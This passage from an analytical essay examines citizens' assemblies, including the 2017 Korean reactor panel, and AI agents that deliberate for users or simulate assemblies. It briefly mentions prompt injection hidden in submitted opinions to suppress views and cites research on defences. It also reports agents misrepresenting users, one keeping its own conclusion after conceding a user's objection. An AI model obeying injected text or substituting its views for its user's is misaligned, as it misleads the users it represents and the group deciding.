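Ordinary opinion polls offer a rough substitute. Aju Daily's *Public opinion split over proposed shutdown of two nuclear reactors* reports that in four Gallup polls between July and September, support for construction ranged from 37% to 42% and opposition from 38% to 42%. The Korea Post reports that a Realmeter poll in the week of the verdict found 43.2% for finishing the project and 43.8% for abandoning it. So there is no sign that the panel shifted because national opinion did.

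But these polls can also make the effect of deliberation look larger than it was. In the commission's own first survey, before anyone had opened the booklet, 57% of the people with a view supported finishing. The panel's final 59.5% was about ten points above the even split in the polls, but most of that gap existed in the first survey, perhaps because the pollsters worded their questions differently or pressed undecided people harder.

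The effect of information is also difficult to separate from the effect of discussion. Members' average score on factual questions rose from 2.8 to 4.8 and then to 6.0. The share of undecided members fell by 11 points before the meeting in Cheonan and by another 21 points during it. The earlier change may reflect conversation as well as the booklet, because the reading period included the Chuseok holiday, when many Koreans visit their families, and some members probably argued about the reactors at home. The meeting gave members information as well as discussion, since it included speeches and questions to experts alongside small groups. Members also knew they would soon have to give a final answer, which may be enough to make people decide.

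To separate these effects, organisers could randomly assign some recruits to read the materials alone, others to read and discuss them, and others to do neither. The difference between those who only read and those who did neither would be the effect of the information. Any difference between those who only read and those who also discussed the materials would be the effect of discussion.

America in One Room, a poll that Fishkin and his colleagues held in Texas in September 2019, had a control group. More than 500 registered voters deliberated over a long weekend, while a separate sample stayed at home and answered the same questions. Among Republicans who deliberated, support for making undocumented immigrants leave the country before they could apply to live there legally fell from 79% to 40%. The control group showed no comparable change. About a year later, the deliberators still differed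 from the control group in how they voted. The comparison makes it unlikely that news events caused the shift, but it doesn't show how much was due to reading, talking or being treated as an honoured guest for a weekend.

A meta-analysis of 100 quantitative studies published between 1980 and 2020 found that mini-publics change members' views on policy and increase their knowledge, reasoning skills and confidence in their own political abilities. The gains in knowledge and reasoning are more reassuring than the changes in views, because a biased booklet can also change views. Van der Does and Jacquet reviewed 60 studies in *Small-scale deliberation and mass democracy* and call the evidence for most long-term effects on members tentative.

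The design of a mini-public also seems to matter. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025) compares 22 mini-publics and finds that members' reasoning improved significantly where organisers began with group-building activities and ran a long process. The Korean members had only four hours of small-group discussion in total. *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021) reports that Korean members who thought the process was fair were more likely to change their opinions. Trust may have made them easier to persuade, but changing their minds may also have led them to rate the process as fairer.

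### Polarisation and dominant speakers

Discussion can also make opinions more extreme. In group polarisation, people who already lean one way talk to one another and end up leaning further that way. Most of the arguments they hear support what they already think, and nobody wants to seem lukewarm. Studies tend to find this effect when the discussion does not follow the norms of deliberation, and the opposite effect when it does.

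Random seating does not guarantee mixed groups. If 60% of a panel supports one side and its members form groups of nine at random, about 26% of the groups will have at least seven people on the same side. In nine out of ten of those groups, that side will be the panel's majority. Group polarisation should therefore have enlarged the majority in Cheonan, but among members who chose a side, the share for finishing went from 59.3% to 59.2%. This is only a rough test, because a quarter of the members arrived undecided.

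Another worry is that confident or highly educated members dominate. *The Prospects & Limits of Deliberative Democracy* (Fishkin and Mansbridge, 2017) introduces a collection in which Arthur Lupia and Anne Norton argue that "inequality is always in the room". If they are right, a panel that resembles the country could still end up with the opinions of its most advantaged members. Alice Siu replies that data from deliberative polls show much less distortion than critics expect. Siu has worked with Fishkin on other polls, so independent confirmation would help. Fishkin and Mansbridge say that nobody has systematically studied how inequality operates under different designs.

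The Korean moderators kept members' occupations confidential, which removed one obvious sign of status. Members rated their groups highly, with averages, apparently out of seven, of 5.9 for having actively expressed their own opinions and 6.3 for fair moderation. But people who habitually defer to others may not notice that they are doing it. Recordings would be better evidence, because researchers could count how often each member speaks and check whether the rest of a group moves towards the views of, for example, its men or its graduates.

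### Would another panel agree?

Fishkin claims that a mini-public shows what an informed public would think. According to Fishkin and Mansbridge, this requires a representative sample and good conditions for deliberation. Organisers can't check the Cheonan result by having all of South Korea deliberate, but they could draw several panels from the same population and give them the same question.

If each panel were a fair sample of the same informed public, the results would differ only through the luck of the draw. For two panels of 471 people, with about 60% on one side, the difference should in 95 cases out of 100 be no larger than

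1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 471) ≈ 0.063,

or about 6 percentage points.

Agreement between the panels would be weaker evidence if they all used the same booklet and speakers, because any bias in these would affect every panel. A stronger test would give each panel a different organiser, who would write a new booklet and choose new speakers and moderators to the same standard of balance. If the results then ranged from 45% to 60%, the choice of organiser would probably be affecting the answer. The Korean commission's margin of error does not cover this risk, because all 471 members heard the same speeches, and one unusually good speaker could have moved many of them together.

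Tests like this are rare. The nearest equivalent may be the deliberative polls that eight Texas electricity companies held among their customers between 1996 and 1998. On average, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable power rose from 52% to 84%. This suggests similar panels can move in the same direction. But the companies served different areas and used the same general method, so the polls do not show that independently organised panels would reach the same figure.

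Matsui (2020) compares the Korean poll with one that the Japanese government held in 2012. Support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly in Japan, whereas the Korean panel backed two new reactors. The circumstances were very different, so these results don't necessarily mean that the test failed. Only a year after the Fukushima accident, the Japanese members were considering how much nuclear power their country should have in 2030, while the Koreans had to decide what to do with a partly built plant. The two panels were closer on the long-term question.

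Even if every parallel panel agreed, they might all be wrong about people who never volunteer. In Korea, at least 70% of those who answered the telephone survey did not offer to take part. The quota on initial opinions gave the panel roughly the same starting views as everyone else, but those who did not volunteer might have responded differently to the arguments. To find out, organisers would have to pay a random sample of them enough to attend and see whether their opinions changed as the volunteers' did.

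## AI agents that deliberate for named people

Most people who receive an invitation to a citizens' assembly ignore it. An AI delegate could bring some of them in for the price of a short conversation, but their views would then reach the group only through a chain of steps:

1. The agent interviews the person.
2. It stores what it learned in a profile.
3. When an issue comes up, it uses the profile to write an opinion in the person's name.
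4. It ranks the statements that the group might adopt.
5. A voting rule or another AI model combines the contributions into one conclusion.
6. The person reads what the agent did and corrects it.

Suppose a shift worker in Ulsan tells her agent that she worries about living near the reactors, but that her brother's job depends on them. If her profile records only that she worries about nuclear safety, the agent will write an opinion against the reactors and rank the statements to match. The group will then count her as an opponent, and she will find out only if she reaches the sixth step.

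### What makes a delegate faithful

An obvious test of a delegate is whether it gives the answers its user would give. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose a different one. On their definition, a delegate is faithful if the group reaches an outcome equivalent to the one it would have reached with the person present. They measure how far a set of delegates falls short as

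max over *m* and *Q* of L(E[Q(outcome)] with the people, E[Q(outcome)] with the delegates).

Here *m* is the procedure that turns contributions into an outcome, *Q* gives the value of that outcome to each participant, E is the average over many runs, and L measures the difference. Taking the maximum means judging the delegates by the procedure and valuation under which they do worst.

Jarrett and colleagues argue that testing whether a delegate copies a person's words is too strict, because a delegate can phrase an objection in its own way without changing the result. They argue that the test is also too lenient, because small differences can grow as a discussion proceeds. If a delegate leaves out one objection in the first round, the group may produce a different draft, which everyone will then respond to.

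The two tests can also give different results for a whole group. Suppose 60 users support a proposal and 40 oppose it. If the delegates misjudge one in five users on each side, 12 supporters will appear as opponents and 8 opponents as supporters, so the proposal still wins 56 to 44. If the delegates misjudge only the 12 supporters, it loses 52 to 48. The second set of delegates predicts individuals better but produces the wrong outcome, because all its errors count against the proposal.

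To test their definition, Jarrett and colleagues used records of 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a joint statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The delegates wrote only the criticism in each person's place. They could see the person's opinion on the question and what the person had written on other questions.

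One participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger of two models trained for the task made the same point, while the smaller one simply agreed with the draft. Overall, another AI model estimated that the revised statements were worth about as much to the participants when trained delegates replaced one person or the whole group. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that only the participants themselves could properly confirm this.

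The score from an AI judge fell by 13% when an untrained delegate replaced one person and by 30% when untrained delegates replaced everyone. The drop was probably smaller for one person because the mediator tended to disregard unusual criticisms. Testing by outcomes can therefore count a delegate as faithful even if it drops someone's objection, as long as the procedure would have ignored that objection anyway. The maximum in the formula guards against this only if the test includes procedures in which that person's contribution affects the outcome, and the experiment used just one procedure. Jarrett and colleagues intend their delegates for simulating and improving such procedures, not for replacing people who are accountable for decisions.

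### How Habermolt works

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of real users. A user creates an agent on the site or connects one of their own. The agent chats with the user and saves what it learns in a memory, a free-text document that it uses in every deliberation.

The agent can then take part in two ways. In directed participation, the user picks a deliberation and the agent interviews them about the topic before writing anything. In autonomous participation, the agent runs on a schedule set by the user, looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient, even if the user doesn't know they exist.

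Either way, the agent writes an opinion of two to four sentences. Under its instructions, it should begin with a clear claim and not hedge or present both sides. If the profile gives no clear signal, it should write that it has no clear position. These rules discourage bland answers, but they are a bad fit for the shift worker in Ulsan, whose view has two sides.

The agents do not argue back and forth. Each can read all the opinions and propose a joint statement if it thinks an important position is missing, and each then ranks all the proposed statements. The site picks a winner by the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Suppose nine agents rank three statements about a pair of half-built reactors:

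| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Finish both | Finish one | Finish neither |
| 3 | Finish one | Finish neither | Finish both |
| 2 | Finish neither | Finish both | Finish one |

"Both" beats "one" by 6 to 3, "one" beats "neither" by 7 to 2, and "neither" beats "both" by 5 to 4. Each statement wins once and loses once, so counting victories does not produce a winner. The Schulze method therefore also considers indirect victories. It measures a victory's strength by the winning side's votes, and a chain of victories is as strong as the weakest victory in it. "Both" beats "neither" through "one" with a strength of 6, while "neither" beats "both" directly with a strength of 5. "Both" also beats "one" directly with a strength of 6, while "one" beats "both" through "neither" with a strength of 5. So "finish both" wins, although five of the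 nine agents would rather finish neither.

Now suppose that one of the first four users reads her agent's ranking and finds it wrong. She most wants to finish one reactor, and prefers finishing neither to finishing both. Once she corrects the ranking, "both" beats "one" by only 5 to 4, and "neither" beats "both" by 6 to 3. The chain from "one" through "neither" to "both" now has a strength of 6, against 5 in the other direction, so "finish one" wins. Habermolt recalculates the result after every edit, and a deliberation stays open unless its creator closes it.

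New statements can also arrive at any time. Until an agent ranks a new statement, the site places it in the middle of that agent's existing ranking. Low and colleagues call this an unbiased starting position, but it means the winner may depend partly on placements that neither a user nor an agent has considered.

### What the agents wrote

Low and colleagues reported in May 2026 that Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. To see whether the agents expressed distinct views, the researchers measured how similar in meaning the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions that agents wrote autonomously averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. Agents that users had connected from outside the site scored 0.747, so the similarity probably does not come from one model alone.

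Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who complete one may already have more unusual views. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the users agree. But in one deliberation, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions opened with the words "Technical safety governance is", and it is hard to believe that 36 people would have begun that way.

Longer profiles did not help, since agents with more in their memories gave opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like the other agents' (a correlation of 0.15). Low and colleagues suspect that the model's default view of a topic appears in place of the user's.

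They also compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods, using ten deliberations and two AI judges. The judges used each agent's profile and opinion to decide whether the agent would prefer a given statement to one that a single model had written from all the opinions. Habermolt's statements won 62% of the clear verdicts from one judge and 93% from the other, the best result under both. But they were vague, scoring 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily an official could act on them. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

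Low and colleagues conclude that a statement cannot easily be both specific and representative. The evidence is mixed because the two judges disagreed about the specific statements. One preferred them to the baseline 26% of the time, and the other 87%. No users took part in the comparison, so it shows only which statements suit the profiles, and any mistake in a profile carries over into the result.

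### Predicting one person's answers

Research on delegates overlaps with research on digital twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a digital twin as a model that answers new questions as a particular person would, based on that person's real answers.

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) made an early attempt at political twins in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño and colleagues trained models on half the volunteers and used them to predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right 77% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the predictions were based only on traits such as age, education and political leaning, so they were the same for any two people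 with the same traits. They were also more accurate for liberals and people with a college education.

Later twins were built from far more information. In one study, researchers interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each, and the resulting twins matched people's answers to a later survey 85% as well as the people matched their own earlier answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues report this result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), but point out that the interview data are not public, so others cannot check how far the interviews had already covered the survey questions.

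In a harder test, Peng and colleagues gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions to create a "twin" of that person. They then put new questions to the people and their twins in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. They defined accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between person and twin, measured as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. They also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins', which shows whether the twins' answers reflect differences between people.

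| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Twins given hundreds of a person's answers were hardly more accurate than a model that knew nothing about the person. The answers did improve the correlation, but only to a weak 0.20, and it was lower on political questions. The twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. These results come mainly from GPT-4.1. Other models, up to Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall, but they are all older than the best models of late 2026.

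*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for models that filled in a personality questionnaire using someone's social media posts. The posts did not consistently improve the answers, and longer extracts did not steadily reduce the errors. These were also older models, and a personality test is quite different from a policy debate, but the result fits Habermolt's experience with longer profiles.

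For a group decision, it matters most whether the delegates' errors cancel out. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and that the twins' average answer differed significantly from the people's average on 105. For example, the twins were more accepting of algorithms in hiring. Adding more delegates would not remove errors like these, because the delegates share them.

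### When people correct their own agents

A delegate should differ from a twin that somebody else built in that the person it represents can correct it. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people in the United Kingdom helped make agents to represent them on household energy. Each person corrected a written description of themselves, compared the agent's answers to several questions with their own, and refined the description where the answers differed. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well.

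Fell then put new questions to the people and the agents separately, and their answers only partly matched. Some people chose neither side, but no agent did. One question was about slowing electric car charging when renewable power was short. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the person was against the idea and the agent was for it. The people worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents wrote about benefits to the grid. A user who checked only her own agent would see one wrong answer and could not tell that other people's agents were making the same mistake.

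Fell argues that taking part made people trust their agents too much. They had seen the agents fail and then improve on the same questions, which was little evidence of how well the agents would do on others. Some people also adopted the agent's answer because it seemed better than their own. That could be a gain, since a good adviser can help someone work out what they think. But if a person's view shifts towards the agent's, their later agreement is poor evidence that the agent had represented them. With only 12 participants, the study can't show how common these effects are.

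On Habermolt, only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site had ever revised one. Each week, the site emails users about one recent action by their agent that an AI model rates as likely to misrepresent them, with a link for editing it.

The few corrections show what can go wrong. Some users toned down claims, for example by calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. Others added a consideration the agent had left out, and one complained that they didn't understand the opinion at all. When another user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union, the agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion in favour of world government, and the user gave up.

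Correcting an agent usually updates its memory, which affects what it writes next, but doesn't change its earlier opinions on similar topics. Habermolt's agents had written an average of about 15 opinions each. If an agent misrepresented its user one time in ten, independently each time, 15 opinions would have a 79% chance of containing at least one error, which the user would have to find. Low and colleagues observe that this problem gets worse as an agent does more for its user.

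### Unequal influence

Even if every agent represented its user accurately, some agents might influence the outcome more than others. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran 5,947 deliberations in which agents acting for invented people divided a budget among four priorities. An agent pulled the final budget closer to its person's wishes if it wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific percentages or spoke later in each round. Exaggerating the percentages helped less than stating them honestly. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those running on Mistral Large had the least.

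Giving each person one agent does not give them equal influence. People who can afford a better model, or know how to instruct it, may gain an advantage that is hard for others to see. Habermolt limits this advantage by giving every agent one ranking, but a persuasive agent could still affect the statements that others write.

Someone could also attack the process by hiding instructions to the AI in an opinion they submit. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies how such attacks can suppress views or redirect an AI-written consensus, and how training can make models more resistant.

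### What users have agreed to

Anthis and colleagues also asked 746 Americans to try three ways of setting a budget for AI safety. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and decided alone. They saw no significant difference in fairness between taking part and having an agent. The other "participants" were AI personas in all three cases, so the study did not compare agents with a discussion among people. Respondents split evenly when asked which of those two they would prefer.

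People's views of how accurately their agent had represented them explained almost none of the gap between 7.6 and 6.9. Many apparently valued taking part for its own sake. One person wrote of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". This supports Lazar and Manuali, who accept that AI agents might follow people's preferences more faithfully than politicians do, but argue that people who delegate lose the value of participating and the chance to change their minds by meeting opponents.

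People with agents changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points, compared with 15.4 for those who joined the discussion. But people who simply fill in a budget twice will also change some of the numbers, and the study had no such group for comparison.

Users who appoint an agent permit it to act for them, but the scope of that permission depends on what they knew. A user can agree to have an agent without agreeing that it should join a particular deliberation, and can agree to both without endorsing the opinion it writes there or its ranking of the statements.

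It would be reasonable to treat an uncorrected opinion as accepted if the user had read it, had time to object and could do so easily. But a Habermolt user may not know that the deliberation took place, so the 83 people who never revised anything may have been satisfied, busy or unaware. Voters seldom remove a politician mid-term either, but the possibility can restrain the politician. An AI agent has no career to protect, so the right to correct an opinion has little effect until somebody uses it.

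Most of Fell's participants wanted to give general consent, be told about each use and be able to opt out. Silence would then be better evidence of consent, at least when little is at stake. For a decision that binds people, organisers could require each user to approve the opinion and the ranking before they count, though this would take some of the time that delegates are supposed to save.

A less demanding safeguard would be to ask a random sample of users to write their own opinions and rank the statements before seeing what their agents did. Organisers could then rerun the vote with those users' own rankings, which is close to the test Jarrett and colleagues propose. The organisers could also publish how often the agents were wrong and whether the errors favoured one side.

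## Simulated assemblies with no human members

A user can correct her AI delegate if she thinks it has misjudged her, but the personas in a simulated assembly don't represent particular people, so nobody can correct them in this way. Their mistakes can be found only by comparing them with real people, as several research teams have now done.

### How to build one

The fullest comparison so far is probably *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, by Jang and colleagues at KAIST and Seoul National University. They built their assembly in these steps:

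1. **Choose the personas.** The team drew its 640 personas from a public collection of invented Korean profiles grounded in census data, taking four for each of the 160 combinations of sex, age group, education and region.
2. **Instruct the model.** For each persona, a language model receives an age, sex, region, education, occupation and household, along with a short life story, and has to answer as that person.
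3. **Hold a private vote.** Each persona chooses one of two positions, with no neutral option.
4. **Fill a room.** Six personas debate together, usually three from each side.
5. **Debate.** In each of three rounds, every agent adds two to four sentences to a shared transcript.
6. **Vote again.** The agents vote privately after each round. These votes never enter the transcript, so they cannot influence the debate.

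The same language model writes for all six agents in a room. The agents differ only in the text the model receives before each turn.

The transcripts look like good deliberation. Two other AI models classified about 70% of turns in the first round and 94% in the last as responding to a specific earlier point. But Jang and colleagues argue that for an assembly to stand in for a public, its personas must also start with roughly the public's opinions and be affected by what the others say.

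### Whether the personas think like the public

The researchers tested the first property with eight questions from two national surveys, one on the environment and one on the low birth rate. The table shows the percentage who chose the first of two positions. The main model was GPT-6-sol. The last column gives the range across all six models the team tried.

| First position, and the alternative | Real survey | Main model | All six models |
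|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before economic growth | 68 | 90 | 69–100 |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 54 | 43 | 1–43 |
| Climate adaptation before renewable energy | 70 | 97 | 81–100 |
| Renewable technology before recycling | 51 | 12 | 12–71 |
| Flexible work before higher parental-leave pay | 61 | 100 | 80–100 |
| More childcare before a better curriculum | 58 | 79 | 43–92 |
| Tax benefits before cash for families | 56 | 11 | 2–11 |
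| Easier home loans before reserved housing | 53 | 98 | 16–100 |

The main model's personas were off by 31 percentage points on average. They also did no better than chance at reproducing the differences between groups. In 110 comparisons, such as men against women on one question, they put the right group ahead 49 times and the wrong one 51 times, with ten ties. For example, people aged 60 and over in the real survey were slightly keener on environmental penalties than people under 30, but among the personas the oldest group was the least keen.

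Personas in the same demographic group also gave answers that were too alike. In the original questionnaires, respondents picked their top two options from a longer list. On the three environmental questions that the researchers checked, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 4% to 8% of the time, while two personas who shared those traits did so 46% or 47% of the time.

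Adding life stories to the personas didn't make the model more accurate in this test. With no persona, the model missed the survey results by 41 points. Four demographic traits cut the gap to 30, and adding a full life story left it at 31. A reader may still find a persona with a job and a childhood more convincing.

Jang and colleagues tested whether their two-option format had caused the gap by giving the personas the original questionnaires. The gap on the seven comparable questions was again 31 points. In an American version with 256 personas, the results differed from the survey results by 33 points.

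### Whether the agents influence one another

In most of the main model's rooms, the even split at the start became a clear majority by the end. This looks like persuasion, but the agents might have changed sides for some other reason.

To test whether agents change sides because of what the others say, the researchers ran the same agents through what they call a sealed monologue. Each agent again spoke three times and voted after each round, but saw only its own earlier contributions. If the others' contributions were changing agents' votes, agents should change sides much less often in the monologues. Across the six models, agents changed sides 41% to 50% of the time in debates and 39% to 44% in sealed monologues. Rooms also ended with almost the same majorities in both conditions. On family benefits, rooms that began with three agents for tax benefits and three for cash ended almost unanimously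 for cash, whether or not the agents could read one another's contributions, although most of the Koreans in the real survey preferred tax benefits.

Asking the agents the same question again without letting them speak changed 16% of the main model's answers but left the rooms near an even split, so the writing itself seems to matter. The rooms usually drifted towards the side that most personas had chosen in the first survey. The model's default view could be displacing the persona's as the model writes, as may also happen on Habermolt, but the experiments do not establish this.

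When the researchers added a single line to the instructions in the first round reminding each agent which side it had chosen, the share of agents changing sides fell from 48% to zero in the main model, and to between 1% and 15% in the others. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore produce an assembly whose agents often change sides or one whose agents rarely do, and we can learn little about the public from either result.

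Other agents had some influence. On average, the gap between the final results of debates and monologues was about a third of an agent per room larger than the gap between two runs of the same monologue. This difference was largest on environmental penalties, the only question on which the main model's personas were fairly evenly divided, so interaction may matter more when the personas disagree.

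Reading the transcripts would not have revealed any of this, because the monologues scored at least as well as the debates for giving reasons, appealing to the common good and showing respect. Realism is just as poor a guide to how a real body would decide. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) trained personas on transcripts of court hearings, school board meetings and council sessions, and human judges often could not tell the simulated excerpts from real ones. Such simulations are useful for studying how these meetings work, but a simulated school board that sounds realistic can still vote differently from the real one.

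*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) also found good discussion but weak results, in 1,980 runs with groups of five agents on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. The agents' discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 for quality, against 2.98 for a human deliberative poll. But the agents' initial opinions were only about a third as spread out as those of human members, and they moved slightly further apart during deliberation, while the humans' opinions moved closer together.

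Flechtner also measured whether deliberation made the groups' reasoning more consistent. Members rate a list of considerations, such as the importance of cost or safety, and rank the policy options. The group scores well if members agree with each other about the policies to about the same degree as they agree about the considerations, even if they reach different conclusions. Human assemblies gained about 0.10 on this index, and the agents at most 0.03. The agents did best on a local question about a bridge and got worse on contested ones, such as Swiss healthcare reform.

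To give the agents more varied views in a pilot of 60 debates, Flechtner built personas from groups of real assembly members who had given similar answers. The agents started further apart than humans do, but their reasoning still did not improve. They came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies, whereas human members discussing the same topics came to agree more about both, especially the policies.

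Flechtner's set-up may make the agents look more rigid than they are. The final questionnaire showed each agent its previous answers, and Jang and colleagues' results suggest that such a reminder can keep an agent from changing them. The models also date from late 2025. But a reminder at the end cannot explain why the agents began with such similar opinions.

### The reactor panel run again

The 2017 reactor panel allows a more direct test, because its organisers released the individual answers to their first survey. Jang and colleagues chose 498 respondents whose mix of sex, age and initial opinion matched the panel's. They told each agent one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion of the reactors. The agents voted, read a short summary of each side's case, voted again and then debated in 83 groups of six.

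The table gives the percentage in favour of finishing the reactors, among those who chose a side.

| | First vote | After reading | After debate | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | n/a |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
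| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

After the debate, a majority in each of the six models' simulations wanted to halt construction, whereas the real panel of 471 citizens wanted to finish the reactors. Any of these simulations would therefore have given Moon's government the opposite advice. The first votes ranged from overwhelming support to clear opposition, depending only on the model.

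When two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points in their support for the reactors, the agents correctly showed which group was more supportive in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. The information about each person's party probably helped. But the agents' level of support within each group was still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

A simulation of a famous event can also match the real result only because the model learned the outcome in training. All six models had learned that the panel recommended finishing the reactors. The team therefore repeated the test with an invented name for the plant. No model's result came more than two points closer to the real one, and three moved further away.

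In another experiment, each agent read an argument against its current position, and the researchers changed only the label saying where the argument came from. Among GPT-6-sol's agents, 93% switched sides when the argument was labeled as their own previous contribution, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to a fellow participant. The other models' agents also switched most often when the argument was labeled as their own. If agents discount an argument because another member made it, they are poorly suited to showing how people would persuade one another.

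The real panel studied and debated for a month, while the agents had two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each. The researchers wrote these summaries, and five of the six models moved towards halting after reading them, so the wording may account for part of the gap. The models also either ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off or, in at least one case, were well behind the best models of late 2026. The organisers did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether the agents that changed their answers resembled the people who did.

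### Better results from richer information

A simulation can draw on far more than five facts about a person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) conducted the two-hour interviews behind the 85% result for digital twins. In a revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 took the role of each of the 1,052 Americans interviewed and answered questions from a long-running national survey.

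| Source of the answers | Share matching the person's real answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A model that knows the person's demographic traits | 60.4% |
| A model that has read the interview | 69.4% |
| A model that has read the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| An open model also trained on other people's answers | 75.2% |
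| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

This is a good result, since people match their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time. But the demographic agents hardly did better than assuming everyone gives the most common answer. Jang and colleagues' personas performed poorly, as one would expect from this.

Combining interviews with survey answers also roughly halved most of the distortions that Park and colleagues measured, such as answers that vary too little. It did not improve predictions of how people play economic games for real money. The study tested individual answers, not debates, so an agent that matches someone's answers today may not predict what that person would think after three days of discussion. The approach also requires much of the work that simulation was meant to avoid, because somebody has to recruit 1,052 people and get two hours from each of them.

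Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gets better results by giving the model a narrower task. The model receives the real national result for a survey question and predicts only how a particular group, such as young women, will differ from it. Imam's model got the direction of group differences right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple statistical method. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 did about as well as Imam's model when given the same information.

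The tests were different, so this result may not be as much better than Jang and colleagues' 49 out of 110 as it looks. Imam counted only differences too large to be chance, and used surveys from series included in the model's training data. The model also depended on a real starting figure in a trial forecast of how passengers would react to the closure of a metro line. It predicted that 12% would change their behaviour when it was given a standard forecast to adjust, and 45% when it was not. Without the standard forecast, its answers also hardly depended on how long the delay was. Imam founded the company that sells the model, so independent tests would be welcome.

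Organisers of a simulated assembly want to know what the public would think after deliberating. They could supply the result of an ordinary opinion poll as a starting figure, but such a poll doesn't measure what people would think after deliberating.

A good language model may also add less than it appears to. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares 37 models as survey respondents. The best model scored 0.81, about the same as a statistical method fitted to other people's answers (0.82). Real answers from the people in question scored 0.89. The paper finds the models adequate for guessing the direction of an effect in a pilot study but does not support replacing a human sample with them.

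### Why more personas add little evidence

Personas are easy to generate, so a simulation can include a great many of them. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates how adults with different skills would judge Canada's national AI strategy, mentions earlier work that tested a universal basic income on a society of more than 10,000 agents. Using that many agents gives great precision only if their errors are independent.

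Suppose that each of *n* answers has the same variance σ², and that any two of them have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is then

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The average of *m* independent answers has a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent answers that the personas are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For example, with 100 personas and a correlation of 0.5, *m* is 100 / 50.5, or about two. As the number of personas grows, *m* approaches 1/r and never exceeds it, so 10,000 personas would also be equivalent to about two independent answers.

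| Correlation | 100 personas | 640 personas | 10,000 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 640 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 87 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The correlation of 0.5 is only an assumption, but the home-loan question shows how it could arise. The share of personas in favour of easier loans ranged from 16% to 100%, depending on which of the six models wrote the answers. If we treat these models as a random sample of those an organiser might have used, the answers of two personas on the same model have a correlation of about 0.5. The same rough calculation gives correlations between 0.02 and 0.17 for the other seven questions. Even at these lower correlations, the answers from one model would be worth at most about 50 independent answers, and on some questions about six, however many personas it simulated.

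The calculation still makes the simulations look better than they are, because it counts only errors on which the models differ. The correlation was lowest on family benefits, where all six models estimated that few people wanted tax benefits and were wrong by at least 45 points. Mixing several models in one assembly would not remove an error that they share. In Flechtner's experiments, mixed groups began with somewhat more varied opinions than single-model groups, but only about half as varied as those of human groups.

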